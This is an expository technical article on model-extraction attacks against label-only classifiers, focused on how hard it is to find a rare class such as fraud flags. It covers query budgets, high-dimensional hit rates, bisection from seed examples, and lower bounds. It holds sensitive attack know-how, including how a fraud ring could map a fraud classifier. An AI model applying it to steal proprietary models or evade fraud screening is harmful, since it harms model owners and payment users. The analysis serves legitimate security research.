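# Model extraction with a limited number of queries: the problem of finding a rare class in a high-dimensional input space

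## What the attacker is trying to do, and why one rare example matters

In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The attacker sends inputs to the model, records its answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. Usually, the target is a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) that a company keeps on its own server. The company charges customers for each prediction, so anyone with an account can collect answers. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them, most from 2016 or later.

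The number of queries the attacker needs depends partly on how the classes are spread over the input space. If the model assigns a class only in a tiny part of that space, an attacker who picks inputs blindly can use up every query without seeing that class. The copy then lacks the class, and the usual measures of success may not show that it is missing.

### From the first query to the copy

Suppose a payment company screens card transactions with a classifier. Each input is a list of numbers: the amount, the hour, the age of the account, the distance from the cardholder's home, and perhaps dozens more. The classifier answers "allow" or "flag", and it flags 1% of the transactions that real customers make. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) names fraud detection and spam filtering as security applications that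 assume the model stays secret.

The company's classifier is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the surrogate. (In other papers, the target model is also called the "victim" or "oracle", and the surrogate the "substitute", "knockoff" or "clone".) The attacker first chooses a query distribution (a rule for drawing inputs), such as picking uniform random numbers within each field's allowed range or sampling records from a public file. The attacker then repeatedly draws an input, submits it, and stores it with the answer. Once the queries run out, the attacker trains the surrogate on the stored pairs as labelled data. More elaborate attacks train a provisional surrogate earlier and use it to choose the next inputs.

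The query budget, q, is the largest number of inputs the attacker can submit, whether limited by price, rate limits or the risk of detection. If price is the only limit, q may be very large. In the price list that Chandrasekaran and colleagues compiled, Amazon charged $0.0001 per online prediction, so 10,000 queries cost one dollar.

The difficulty of the attack also depends on what the target model returns. With label-only access, it returns just the predicted class. With score access, it also returns a probability or confidence for each class, so the attacker can tell an allowed transaction with a 2% score for "flag" from one with a 30% score. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels of access, from the bare label up to the raw numbers that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities.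 The transaction model gives label-only access, which is the harder case for the attacker.

Researchers in learning theory have long studied much the same problem, called active learning, in which a learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. A membership query is a request for the label of any input the learner constructs, including a transaction that no customer would make. A pool-based label query is a request for the label of an input chosen from a fixed sample of unlabelled data, such as a file of real transactions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that membership queries fit extraction better, because an attacker is not limited to realistic inputs and needs no prior knowledge of the data to construct queries. That seems right about what the attacker may do, but an attacker who can query any input can still make ten thousand useless queries.

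The same paper defines the attack as a formal experiment. Given an error measure Err, a tolerance ε and a budget q, the attacker sends at most q queries and outputs a surrogate, which succeeds if its Err is at most ε. An ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ is one that succeeds with probability at least γ for every target model in a given family. The definition leaves the choice of Err open, and that choice matters a great deal when a class is rare.

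### Copying for accuracy and copying for fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues separate two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working model without paying to build it, while an attacker doing reconnaissance studies the copy to prepare a further attack on the original. In the transaction example, a rival payment company would be the thief, and a fraud ring that wants to know which payments will go through would be doing reconnaissance.

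The two want different copies. Call the distribution of inputs that the target model meets in use, and that its builders trained it for, the natural distribution (samples from it are "in-distribution data" in many papers). The thief cares about task accuracy, which is the share of natural inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer:

accuracy = share of inputs x with surrogate(x) = true class of x

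The fraud ring cares about fidelity, which is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which surrogate and target model agree:

fidelity = share of inputs x with surrogate(x) = target(x)

Suppose the target model wrongly flags every purchase from a brand-new phone. A surrogate built for accuracy should avoid that mistake, while one built for fidelity should reproduce it, since the fraud ring needs to know that a new phone will get the payment stopped. Functional equivalence goes further and requires the two models to agree on every possible input, realistic or not. This means 100% fidelity on every input distribution, and Jagielski and colleagues call it the hardest goal an attacker can pursue with only input-output pairs.

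An attacker whose queries have all come back "allow" has made little progress towards any of these goals.

### The wait for the first flag

The minority class, here "flag", is the one that receives a small share of the inputs under discussion. The hit rate, p, is the probability that the target model assigns the minority class to a single query drawn from a stated query distribution.

One query misses with probability 1 − p. If the attacker draws the queries independently, all q of them miss with probability (1 − p)^q, so the chance of at least one hit is

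1 − (1 − p)^q.

The probability that the attacker has found no rare example after k queries is (1 − p)^k. The expected number of queries up to and including the first hit is the sum of these probabilities over k = 0, 1, 2, and so on, which is a geometric series equal to 1/p.

To plan a budget, the attacker picks a failure probability δ and asks for (1 − p)^q ≤ δ. Since 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the left side is at most e^(−pq), and that falls to δ once

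q ≥ ln(1/δ)/p.

For small p this is very nearly the exact requirement as well as a sufficient one.

If p = 0.0001, an attacker who makes 1,000 queries has about a 9.5% chance of finding a flagged input. Finding one takes 10,000 queries on average, but an attacker who stops at 10,000 still fails about 37% of the time. A 95% chance of success takes ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 queries, and a 99% chance takes about 46,000.

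The attacker doesn't know the hit rate p. After 10,000 answers of "allow", the attacker can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.0003. The rare class could be common enough that another 10,000 queries would probably find it, or so rare that finding it would take another million, or the model might never flag anything.

### One percent of which inputs?

The hit rate p depends on the distribution the attacker draws from, while the 1% in the description of the transaction model describes the natural distribution. Two made-up versions of the model show how much the two numbers can differ.

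In the first version, the model flags every payment above 5,000 euros. Only one in a hundred real payments is above that amount, so the flagged class is rare in real data. The service accepts amounts up to 10,000 euros, so an attacker who draws amounts uniformly from that range exceeds 5,000 half the time and has a 97% chance of getting at least one flag in five queries.

In the second version, the model flags a payment only when the amount is large, the time is in the small hours, the account is new, and the location is far from home. Each condition covers one tenth of its field's allowed range. These features tend to occur together in real transactions because they are typical of stolen cards, and the model again flags 1% of real payments. Uniform random inputs vary each field independently, so they meet all four conditions with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, the hit rate worked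 through above. Each further condition of the same kind divides that probability by ten, so a growing number of dimensions can put a class out of a blind attacker's reach.

An attacker who could draw from real transactions would have a hit rate of 1% in both versions and would need about 300 queries for a 95% chance of finding the rare class. With uniformly random queries, the attacker would need five in one version and 30,000 in the other, even though the class is equally prevalent in both. The difference between 300 and 30,000 suggests how much some knowledge of the data can help. The 30,000 applies only to uniform sampling, and an attacker who chooses inputs differently may find the same class easily. We can't tell from the 1% prevalence or the 0.0001 hit rate whether any strategy could find it with few queries.

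### What the first flag buys

Until the attacker finds a first rare example, every stored pair has the answer "allow", so a constant surrogate, a copy that gives the majority answer for every input, fits the pairs perfectly. No training method can fix this. *Dagger* (2026), an attack on graph neural networks (models that classify the nodes of a network, such as linked users), handles imbalanced answers with class-balanced sampling, which repeats minority examples during training until every class supplies as many as the largest one. This corrects a bias towards the majority when the attacker has a few minority examples, but it can't help when there are none to repeat.

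Once the attacker has one flagged input, finding a point on the boundary between flagged and allowed inputs takes few queries. This input is a seed example, meaning a minority-class input that the attacker either had from the start or has just found. Somewhere along a straight line from the seed example to any allowed input, the model's answer switches. Querying the midpoint shows which half contains a switch, and querying the midpoint of that half narrows it further. Twenty such queries locate a switch to within a millionth of the line's length, compared with the 10,000 queries needed on average to find the seed example.

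*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this search into an attack on classifiers of tabular data (rows of named fields, like the transactions). The method pairs inputs that received different answers and bisects between them, and it also generates varied new inputs to avoid staying close to its starting points. It starts with one or five inputs of every class, drawn from a reserved part of the dataset. This is a fair assumption for many tasks, since an attacker can often obtain an example of each class. For the four-field transaction model, however, it would give the attacker the rare-class example, which takes the most queries to find, and a query count that starts from the seed examples would omit most of the queries needed.

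Methods described as needing no data can run into the same trouble at their first step. Chandrasekaran and colleagues extract one family of non-linear classifiers by labelling some uniformly random inputs, training a first model on them, and then repeatedly querying the point where the current model's prediction is least certain. If every initial input is labelled "allow", the first model has no boundary to guide the next query. They acknowledge that some algorithms of this type assume labelled data to start from, and that generating it at random may hurt performance.

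The attacker still has work to do after finding the first flagged input. Bisection finds a single point on the boundary, and mapping a flagged region with a complicated shape may take many more. Having only one flagged example among 10,000 also biases ordinary training heavily towards "allow". But the attacker can reduce both problems by choosing further queries well, using the flagged example as a seed.

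### What an average hides

On 10,000 natural transactions, the target model flags 100 and allows 9,900. The constant surrogate allows all of them, so it agrees with the target model on 9,900, a fidelity of 99%, but misses all 100 that the target flags. In the formal experiment, if Err is the rate of disagreement on natural inputs and ε is 0.01, the surrogate counts as a successful extraction with zero queries.

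By comparison, a surrogate from an attack that found some flagged inputs might catch 80 of the 100 but also flag 120 transactions that the target model allows.

| Target model's answer | Constant surrogate: allow | Constant surrogate: flag | Second surrogate: allow | Second surrogate: flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow (9,900) | 9,900 | 0 | 9,780 | 120 |
| Flag (100) | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The second surrogate agrees with the target model on 9,860 transactions, a fidelity of 98.6%. This is lower than the constant surrogate's fidelity, but the second surrogate is the better copy for anyone who wants to use the model for its purpose. The difference shows up in per-class recall, which is the share of inputs the target model puts in a class that the surrogate also puts in that class. The constant surrogate scores 100% on "allow" and 0% on "flag", while the second surrogate scores 98.8% and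 80%.

Researchers do not agree on which measures to report. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) checked 47 papers on stealing image classifiers for accuracy, fidelity and transferability (how often an input doctored to fool the surrogate also fools the target model). No measure appeared in all 47. They recommend reporting both accuracy and fidelity, and giving the target model's accuracy too, because the surrogate's means little without it. Both recommendations are sound, but accuracy and fidelity as they define them are averages over the whole test set. The constant surrogate therefore does well on both when the test set has natural class frequencies and the class is rare, so papers should also report recall for each class.

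Fidelity also depends heavily on which inputs are used to measure it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues defined two error rates, one over a test set that resembles the training data and one over uniformly random inputs. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage, including the target model's own training images (pictures of clothing), and varied only the random choices made in training. The copies reached about 93% fidelity on test images and about 60% on uniform inputs. In *SoK* (2026), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday review 25 studies of attacks that exploit the explanations some services attach to their predictions. They note that a copied decision tree can score high on natural data and still miss whole branches that natural inputs never reach, so they prefer uniform inputs as an additional test when a paper claims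 to have recovered the full function.

However, a uniform test alone does not solve the problem. It exposes the constant surrogate in the 5,000-euro version of the transaction model, where fidelity drops to 50%. In the four-field version it makes the problem worse, because the constant surrogate agrees with the target model on 99.99% of uniform inputs. In the 2016 paper, 10,000 uniform points were enough for stable error estimates on the models analysed. For the four-field model, 10,000 points would contain one flagged input on average and none at all 37% of the time, which is too few to estimate recall. An evaluator who owns the target model can construct flagged inputs instead, which the attacker cannot do.

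Even when classes are reasonably balanced, a high average fidelity doesn't show which people the errors affect. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, extracted networks that predict income, employment and house moves from US census records. They then made 5,000 slight variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off a few of its units. Under one of their two attacks, fidelity stayed above 91% on all three tasks. Yet on the income task, with the mildest changes, at least one variant disagreed with the reference surrogate on 8% to 10% of people, and 20% to 74% of people got a different answer from at least one variant. The second range is less alarming than it looks, because it counts a person even if only one of the 5,000 variants disagrees. The 8% to 10% is harder to dismiss, because a single variant disagrees on that many people.

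Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, an upper limit set by the experimenter, from the number of queries an attack actually needs, which may be much smaller. They also want the total to include the inputs an attacker labels to check the surrogate. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against the number of queries used, rather than giving only the final value. They also recommend stating what counts as a query, because one request for an explanation can trigger many evaluations of the target model internally.

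With a rare class, that curve should show recall as well. Fidelity on natural transactions stays at 99% until the first hit. It may then fall, as it would for the second surrogate in the table, even though the attack has started to work. Recall on "flag" stays at zero until the first hit and then rises. Averaging over repeated attacks hides this change, since at p = 0.0001 and 10,000 uniform queries, 37% of runs end without a flagged example. If the other 63% reached a recall of 80%, the mean would be about 51%, though no run had a recall near that. It is better to report the share of runs without a hit and, separately, the recall of the rest.

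## How random queries miss a class as the number of dimensions grows

An attacker who draws inputs at random needs 1/p queries on average to see the rare class once, where p is the probability that a random input belongs to that class. For classes with a simple shape, p is a volume that can be calculated exactly.

Suppose the target model takes d numerical features, each rescaled to range from 0 to 1. Every input is then a point in a d-dimensional cube of volume 1. If the attacker draws each feature uniformly and independently, the probability that a query lands in a given region equals that region's volume. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the weakest extraction attacker in the same way. When only part of the input space gives useful answers, the probability that a random guess is useful equals that part's share of the space.

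### A condition on every feature

Take a class that requires every feature to lie in some interval of length 0.9. With one feature, a uniform draw lands in the interval with probability 0.9. With two features the class is a square of side 0.9, whose area is 0.81. Each further feature multiplies the hit rate by 0.9 again, so with d features

p = 0.9^d.

The probability that a random query lands in the class is about 0.35 at d = 10, 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ at d = 100 and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ at d = 1,000. Every 22 extra features make the class about ten times rarer. At d = 100 the attacker needs 38,000 queries on average to find it, which would cost less than four dollars at Amazon's old price of $0.0001 per prediction. At d = 1,000 no attacker could afford enough queries.

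Each condition excludes only a tenth of one feature's range. But to fill even 1% of the cube, a class of this shape needs intervals of length 0.01^(1/d), which is 0.955 at d = 100 and 0.995 at d = 1,000.

The class that random queries miss may be the common one in real data. Suppose the transaction model has 50 fields and allows a payment only if every field is within its usual range, which covers 90% of the permitted values. Real customers seldom leave these ranges, so the model can allow 99% of real payments. A uniform random input meets all 50 conditions with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. The attacker gets "flag" 99.5% of the time and needs 194 queries on average to get the first "allow".

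*Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) uses the same product to show that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cube lies close to its surface. Shrinking a cube by a tenth about its centre leaves 0.9^d of the original volume, and the rest is in the shell around the smaller cube. At d = 100, a random query almost certainly has at least one feature within 0.05 of an end of its range.

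### A ball that touches every face

A class may instead consist of all inputs close to one typical example. The simplest version is a ball of radius 1/2 at the centre of the cube, which touches every face. The mathematician Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, derives the volume of a ball of radius 1, and multiplying by r^d gives the volume for radius r:

V = π^(d/2) × r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1).

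Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; for a whole number m, Γ(m + 1) = m!. When d is even and r = 1/2, the formula simplifies to

p = (π/4)^(d/2) / (d/2)!

At d = 2 this share is π/4, or 0.785. At d = 10 it is 0.299/120, or 0.0025, and at d = 20 it is 0.0893/3,628,800, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The factorial in the denominator makes the ball's share shrink much faster than the box's. At d = 100 the ball's share is about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰, and *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* (American Scientist, 2011) notes that a trillion random points would almost certainly all miss the ball, even though it is the largest that fits in the cube.

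Adding up squared distances makes the collapse easier to understand. A point is in the ball if the squared differences between its features and 1/2 add up to at most 1/4. For a uniform feature, the squared difference averages 1/12, so the total averages d/12. This average equals the limit at d = 3 and is nearly seven times the limit at d = 20. The typical distance from the centre grows like √(d/12), while the ball's radius stays at 1/2.

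A ball would still cover a substantial share of the cube if its radius grew to match the typical distance of an input from the centre. At d = 100, that distance is about 2.9. A ball of radius 3 contains about 81% of the cube, while one of radius 2.5 contains only about 0.2%.

### Why an average stays near one half

The jump from 0.2% to 81% is an example of concentration, which means that a sum of many independent contributions is nearly always close to its mean, relative to its size. Concentration can make a class rare even when the class's definition doesn't restrict any individual feature.

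Take the class "the average of the features exceeds 0.6". One uniform feature has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The average of d independent features also has mean 1/2, but its variance is 1/(12d), so its standard deviation is

σ = 1/√(12d).

At d = 100 the standard deviation is 0.029, so 0.6 is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. At d = 400 it is 0.014, and 0.6 is 6.9 standard deviations above the mean. By the central limit theorem, the average nearly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, whose upper tail gives hit rates of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ at d = 100 and 2.1 × 10⁻¹² at d = 400. The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails, with hit rates of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.6 × 10⁻¹². With only ten features, the hit rate is 0.14.

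A bound in Ball shows that the decline is exponential without relying on the normal curve. If the squares of the weights a₁, …, a_d sum to 1, then

Pr(|Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − 1/2)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−6t²).

With equal weights of 1/√d, an average above 0.6 means a weighted sum above t = 0.1√d. High and low averages are equally likely, so the hit rate is at most half the bound, or e^(−0.06d). This upper limit is ten times the true hit rate at d = 100, but it falls by a factor of about 400 with each additional 100 features.

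In a cube with side 1 and d = 100, a random point lies about 2.9 from the centre, about 2.9 from the nearest corner, and about 2.8 from the nearest midpoint of a face. Wegner places most of the volume near the middles of the faces, while Ball and American Scientist place it in the corners, but these distances are all too large compared with the side for either description to be taken literally. Wegner's practical conclusion that random draws undersample both the corners and the interior still holds, whereas an attacker who constructs inputs can place them directly in either region.

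### The single query that random sampling never makes

An input with every feature set to its maximum has an average of 1, which is above 0.6 in any number of dimensions. Querying it once finds the class, while uniform sampling needs about 620 billion queries on average at d = 400.

The centre of the cube does the same for the other two classes. It lies inside the ball, and also inside the box, because any interval of length 0.9 between 0 and 1 contains 0.5. A low hit rate under uniform sampling therefore doesn't prove that a class is hard to find. At d = 1,000, the uniform hit rate for the box class is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, but one query with every feature at 0.5 finds it.

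These are membership queries, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues allow the attacker. An attacker limited to a file of sampled inputs might be unable to make any of them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) shows the difference in just two dimensions. It places n sampled points along a convex curve, so that a straight line can separate any one point from all the others. If that point has the rare label, an attacker limited to the file may have to test nearly all n points. An attacker who can also query points off the curve can locate the line with a number of queries that grows logarithmically with n.

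The maximum query relies on knowing which direction to move each feature. With 100 features, consider the class "the average of the first 50 exceeds the average of the last 50 by more than 0.2". A uniform random query hits this class with exactly the same probability as the earlier class, because replacing x by 1 − x in the last 50 features turns one class into the other. But when every feature is at its maximum, the two averages are equal, so the query misses.

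An attacker who doesn't know the directions can still do better than uniform sampling by setting each feature at random to its minimum or maximum. These values have variance 1/4 instead of 1/12, so their averages tend to fall further from the middle. With 100 features, the hit rate rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.8%, or one hit in 57 queries. For the same class with 400 features, split into two halves of 200, it rises from 1.6 × 10⁻¹² to about one in 40,000.

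When features have no upper limit, an attacker can query points further from the origin. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study linear boundaries for inputs whose features follow independent standard normal distributions. Such inputs also concentrate at a similar distance from the origin, which was close to 10 in a simulation by Wegner with 100 features. If the boundary is 4 units from the origin, a random input falls beyond it with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the input by ten has the same effect as moving the boundary to 0.4 units from the origin, which raises the probability to about 0.34. The attacker then needs about three queries instead of 32,000.

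Diakonikolas and colleagues warn that this trick fails with even a tiny amount of noise. The noise level is the share of natural inputs with a wrong label. Natural inputs almost never lie that far out, so a target model could label distant inputs arbitrarily and still count as almost noise-free.

The same problem affects extreme queries to real networks, since developers train them on natural inputs and have little reason to care about their outputs on other inputs. Shafran and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by giving plausible but false answers to inputs that the target model classified with low confidence. This made surrogates less accurate, especially when the attacker had little natural data. An extreme query may also return the rare label from a region that contains no natural inputs. Wang and Dughmi therefore assume that the learner can draw unlabelled samples from the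 natural distribution. Without any knowledge of that distribution, all the natural inputs might lie away from the points the learner queries.

### When extra features do no harm

A class whose linear boundary passes through the centre of the cube has a hit rate of 1/2 in any number of dimensions. Replacing every feature x by 1 − x moves an input to its mirror image on the other side of the boundary, so the two sides have equal volume. An attacker can therefore see both classes in two queries by submitting any point off the boundary and then its mirror image. The class "the average exceeds 0.5" is an example, but at d = 400, raising its threshold to 0.6 cuts the hit rate from 1/2 to 1.6 × 10⁻¹².

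Irrelevant features don't lower the hit rate either. If a model flags an input when three particular features are all in the top fifth of their ranges, the hit rate is 0.2³ = 0.008, whether the model takes three features or 3,000. The attacker doesn't need to know which three matter. Likewise, the four-field transaction model would keep its hit rate of 0.0001 if the company added forty fields that the model ignored.

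Many models use all their features but depend mostly on a few. Ball notes that a weighted sum with all its weight on one coordinate equals that coordinate, so it need not follow a normal curve. Suppose one feature carries half the weight in an average and the rest share the other half. With many features, the rest together contribute close to 0.25, so the weighted average exceeds 0.6 when the heavy feature exceeds about 0.7. The hit rate is therefore about 0.3 whether there are 100 features or 10,000.

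A class can also be rare when there is only one feature. If a model flags only amounts in a narrow band covering one ten-thousandth of the permitted range, a uniformly random query has a 0.0001 probability of landing in that band. Wang and Dughmi use narrow intervals as their example of a class that stays hard to find even with constructed queries.

The table converts these hit rates into the average number of uniform random queries up to and including the first hit.

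| Class | Features (d) | Hit rate | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature in an interval of length 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Every feature in an interval of length 0.9 | 100 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 38,000 |
| Every feature in an interval of length 0.9 | 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| Ball touching every face | 2 | 0.785 | 1.3 |
| Ball touching every face | 10 | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Ball touching every face | 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 41 million |
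| Average exceeds 0.6 | 10 | 0.14 | 7.2 |
| Average exceeds 0.6 | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 |
| Average exceeds 0.6 | 400 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 620 billion |
| One side of a linear boundary through the centre | any | 0.5 | 2 |
| Three particular features in their top fifth | 3 or more | 0.008 | 125 |
| One feature in a band of length 0.0001 | 1 or more | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

### Counting conditions instead of features

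If a class requires k conditions, and the query distribution meets them independently with probabilities p₁, …, p_k, the hit rate is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

The hit rate in this formula doesn't depend on the total number of features, because a feature with no condition contributes a factor of 1. The class "the average exceeds 0.6" doesn't fit the formula exactly, because no single feature has to be high. But many independent draws still have to be high by chance, so its hit rate also falls exponentially as the number of features grows.

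This makes it hard to guess a hit rate from the size of a real model's input. An image classifier may take thousands of pixel values, but its classes are not simple boxes or balls. The measured share of useful random inputs also depends heavily on how "useful" is defined. For one image classifier, Shafran and colleagues measured a share of 59% or 0.00001%, depending on how they scaled the model's confidence scores.

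The attacker can raise the probability of meeting each condition by learning about each feature. With 100 conditions, raising each probability from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the hit rate from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.37. With 1,000 conditions, though, a probability of 0.99 for each gives a hit rate of only 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, because small errors about each feature still compound.

The attacker can also make the features dependent on each other, for example by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 and using it for every feature. The average then exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4 in any number of dimensions, and the query lands in the ball with probability 1/√d, which is 22% at d = 20. But this does not help find the class defined by comparing the average of the first 50 features with the average of the last 50, because the two averages are always equal.

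For some classes, setting features to extreme or equal values doesn't help find the class. Suppose a model flags an input only if each of 39 features lies in one particular half of its range, and the attacker has no idea which halves. A uniformly random query hits this class with probability 2⁻³⁹, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹², about the same as for "the average exceeds 0.6" with 400 features. A single query with every feature at its maximum always finds the average class, but here it tests only one of 2³⁹ equally likely combinations of halves, and a miss rules out only that combination.

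## Limits that hold for every query strategy

In the example with 39 features, each miss ruled out only one combination of halves. With label-only access, an attacker can't do better by choosing each new input based on earlier answers until the first hit, because every answer before then is the same.

### The bound and its proof

Suppose a target model answers "allow" or "flag", and let R be the set of inputs it flags. The attacker doesn't know where R lies, so we can treat its location as random. The proof assumes only that any given input lies in R with probability at most p. Earlier, p was the probability that a random query hits a fixed class, whereas here the input is fixed and the class is random. The two probabilities are equal if R always fills the same share of the input space and is equally likely to cover any input.

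A strategy is a rule for choosing the next input from the answers so far. If the rule involves no randomness, its first input, x₁, is the same for every target model, since there are no answers yet. If the answer to x₁ is "allow", the rule determines x₂, and if the answer to x₂ is also "allow", it determines x₃, and so on. Before the attack begins, the attacker could therefore list the inputs x₁, …, x_q that the strategy will submit as long as every answer is "allow".

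If R contains none of the inputs on this list, every answer is "allow" and the attack ends without a hit. A hit therefore requires at least one of them to lie in R. Each does so with probability at most p, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So

Pr(hit within q queries) ≤ qp.

A strategy may also make random choices. Once we fix those choices, the strategy is deterministic, so its success probability is at most qp. This holds however the choices turn out, so the average success probability is also at most qp. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) uses the same argument for a related problem, recovering a hidden backdoor (a secret trigger built into a model to change its output). The attacker must name the trigger from a list of N candidates, which allows one extra guess after the q queries. If each query can single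 out at most one candidate, the attacker succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/N.

Blind sampling comes close to the limit. At p = 0.0001, it has a 9.5% chance of a hit in a thousand queries, and no strategy can exceed 10%. For a 95% chance, every strategy needs at least 9,500 queries, while blind sampling needs about 30,000. Choosing queries cleverly can therefore reduce the number needed to get the first hit by at most a factor of about three, mainly by never testing the same place twice.

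The bound applies to a family of possible models and not to one known model, because for any particular model there is a strategy that finds the class immediately by submitting an input that the model flags. No strategy can guarantee finding the class in few queries when the attacker doesn't know which model in the family it is querying. This fits the formal experiment of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, in which an attack must succeed with probability at least γ on every model in a family. The average success probability over the possible locations of R is at most qp, so the success probability is at most qp for at least one location. An attack that finds the class with probability γ in every location therefore needs at least γ/p queries.

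With more than two classes, the answers before the first hit can differ. The proof still works if the common classes carry no information about where the rare one lies. An attacker who knew all their boundaries in advance could then predict every answer before the first hit, so the queries up to that point would still form a fixed list. In a real model, the common classes may well carry such information, for instance if the rare class always lies between two of them.

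### One secret combination of 40 bits

Adding a fortieth feature to the earlier example gives 2⁴⁰ combinations of halves, or about 1.1 trillion. Only the choice of half matters for each feature, so an input amounts to a string of 40 bits, and the model flags exactly one string. If the model's owner picked that string by tossing a coin 40 times, p is 2⁻⁴⁰. A billion queries then succeed with probability at most

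10⁹/2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009,

which is below 0.1%. At Amazon's old price they would cost $100,000. An even chance of success would take 550 billion queries and $55 million.

The search is difficult both because there are many strings and because each answer gives the attacker little information. If the model also returned a score that counted the correct bits, the attacker could flip one bit at a time and find the combination in about 40 queries.

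Angluin (1988) proved the classical version of this limit in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The learner knows that the class contains exactly one string of n bits and must identify it with certainty. Angluin imagines an opponent who has not chosen the string in advance and answers "no" to every membership query. Each answer rules out at most one string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, after which only one string is left.

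The limit still holds if the learner may also propose a complete answer and receive a counterexample when it is wrong. If the learner proposes the string 0110, the opponent can offer 0110 as the counterexample, which again rules out one string. But this is only because Angluin's setting requires every proposal to be one of the possible classes. If the learner could propose that the class is empty, the only possible counterexample would be the secret string. In extraction, this would mean asking whether the constant surrogate is correct and receiving a seed example in reply. An attacker can't do this, because a prediction service only classifies the inputs that customers send it.

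Such a class might look too contrived for a neural network, but a very small network can contain one. Jagielski and colleagues build it from k features, using three hidden units per feature. The three units together produce a bump, which is positive only when the feature is close to one particular value. The network adds the k bumps, subtracts k − 1, and outputs zero if the result is negative. With each bump scaled to peak at 1, the output can be above zero only if all k features are near their secret values. (The published formula makes each bump peak at 1/2, which would keep the output at zero whenever k is 2 or more, but doubling the bumps repairs it.)

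Pixels usually take 256 values, so five of them have 256⁵ = 2⁴⁰ combinations, as many as the 40-bit string. Fifteen hidden units are therefore enough to hide a class from a billion queries. The result also holds when the attacker sees the network's raw output, because that output is zero for every miss. The proof requires that misses reveal nothing about where the class is, and label-only access is the most common way to meet this condition.

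Anyone with this network's weights could read the secret values from them, but that isn't true of every network. Jagielski and colleagues describe another network that gives a non-zero output only if some subset of a list of numbers adds up to a chosen total. No known method finds such a subset quickly in all cases, so even an owner with full access to a model may be unable to tell whether one of its classes is empty.

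### How much an answer can reveal

Counting possible answers gives a second limit. Suppose the target model is one of N binary classifiers and the attacker wants to know which. After q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q different records of the attack. Two classifiers that produce the same record lead the attacker to the same conclusion, so identifying every classifier correctly requires 2^q ≥ N, or

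q ≥ log₂ N.

Randomising the learner barely helps here either. In *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014) prove that a randomised learner needs at least log₂ N − 1 queries to identify one of N classifiers with probability at least three quarters. They believed the result was common knowledge but couldn't find a published proof. Their proof again fixes the learner's coin tosses. If the learner succeeds three quarters of the time on average, some fixed set of tosses must identify at least half of the classifiers, and identifying one of N/2 classifiers takes at least log₂ N − 1 answers.

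For the 40-bit combination this limit is only 40 queries, while the true requirement is about a trillion. The logarithm assumes that every answer splits the remaining candidates in half. An answer that the attacker could have predicted carries much less than one bit. If the attacker expects "flag" with probability p, the average information in the answer, in bits, is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

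A query supplies one bit on average when the probability p of a hit is 1/2, but only about 0.0015 bits when p = 0.0001. At that rate, learning 1,000 bits about the target model (about 31 weights of 32 bits each) takes at least 1,000/0.00147, or about 680,000, queries. About 68 of those would be hits, which would supply 13.3 bits each and 90% of the information in total. Each "allow" would supply 0.00014 bits. The first query about the secret combination supplies an average of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits, which is why 40 is such a poor guide to the number of queries needed.

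The figure of 680,000 queries applies only while the hit rate stays at 0.0001. After the first hit, which takes 10,000 queries on average, the attacker can query near the boundary, where the two answers are about equally likely and each one provides up to one bit. If the attacker can find queries whose answers are that uncertain, another 1,000 might provide the remaining information, for an average total of about 11,000.

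### What a long run of "allow" does establish

A thousand identical answers still tell the attacker something. Go back to a fixed target model and independent draws from one query distribution. The chance of q misses, (1 − p)^q, is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/q, because ln 20 is 2.996. After q queries without a hit, the attacker can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/q.

The 95% confidence refers to the procedure. If p were 3/q or more, at most one run in twenty would have no hits. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

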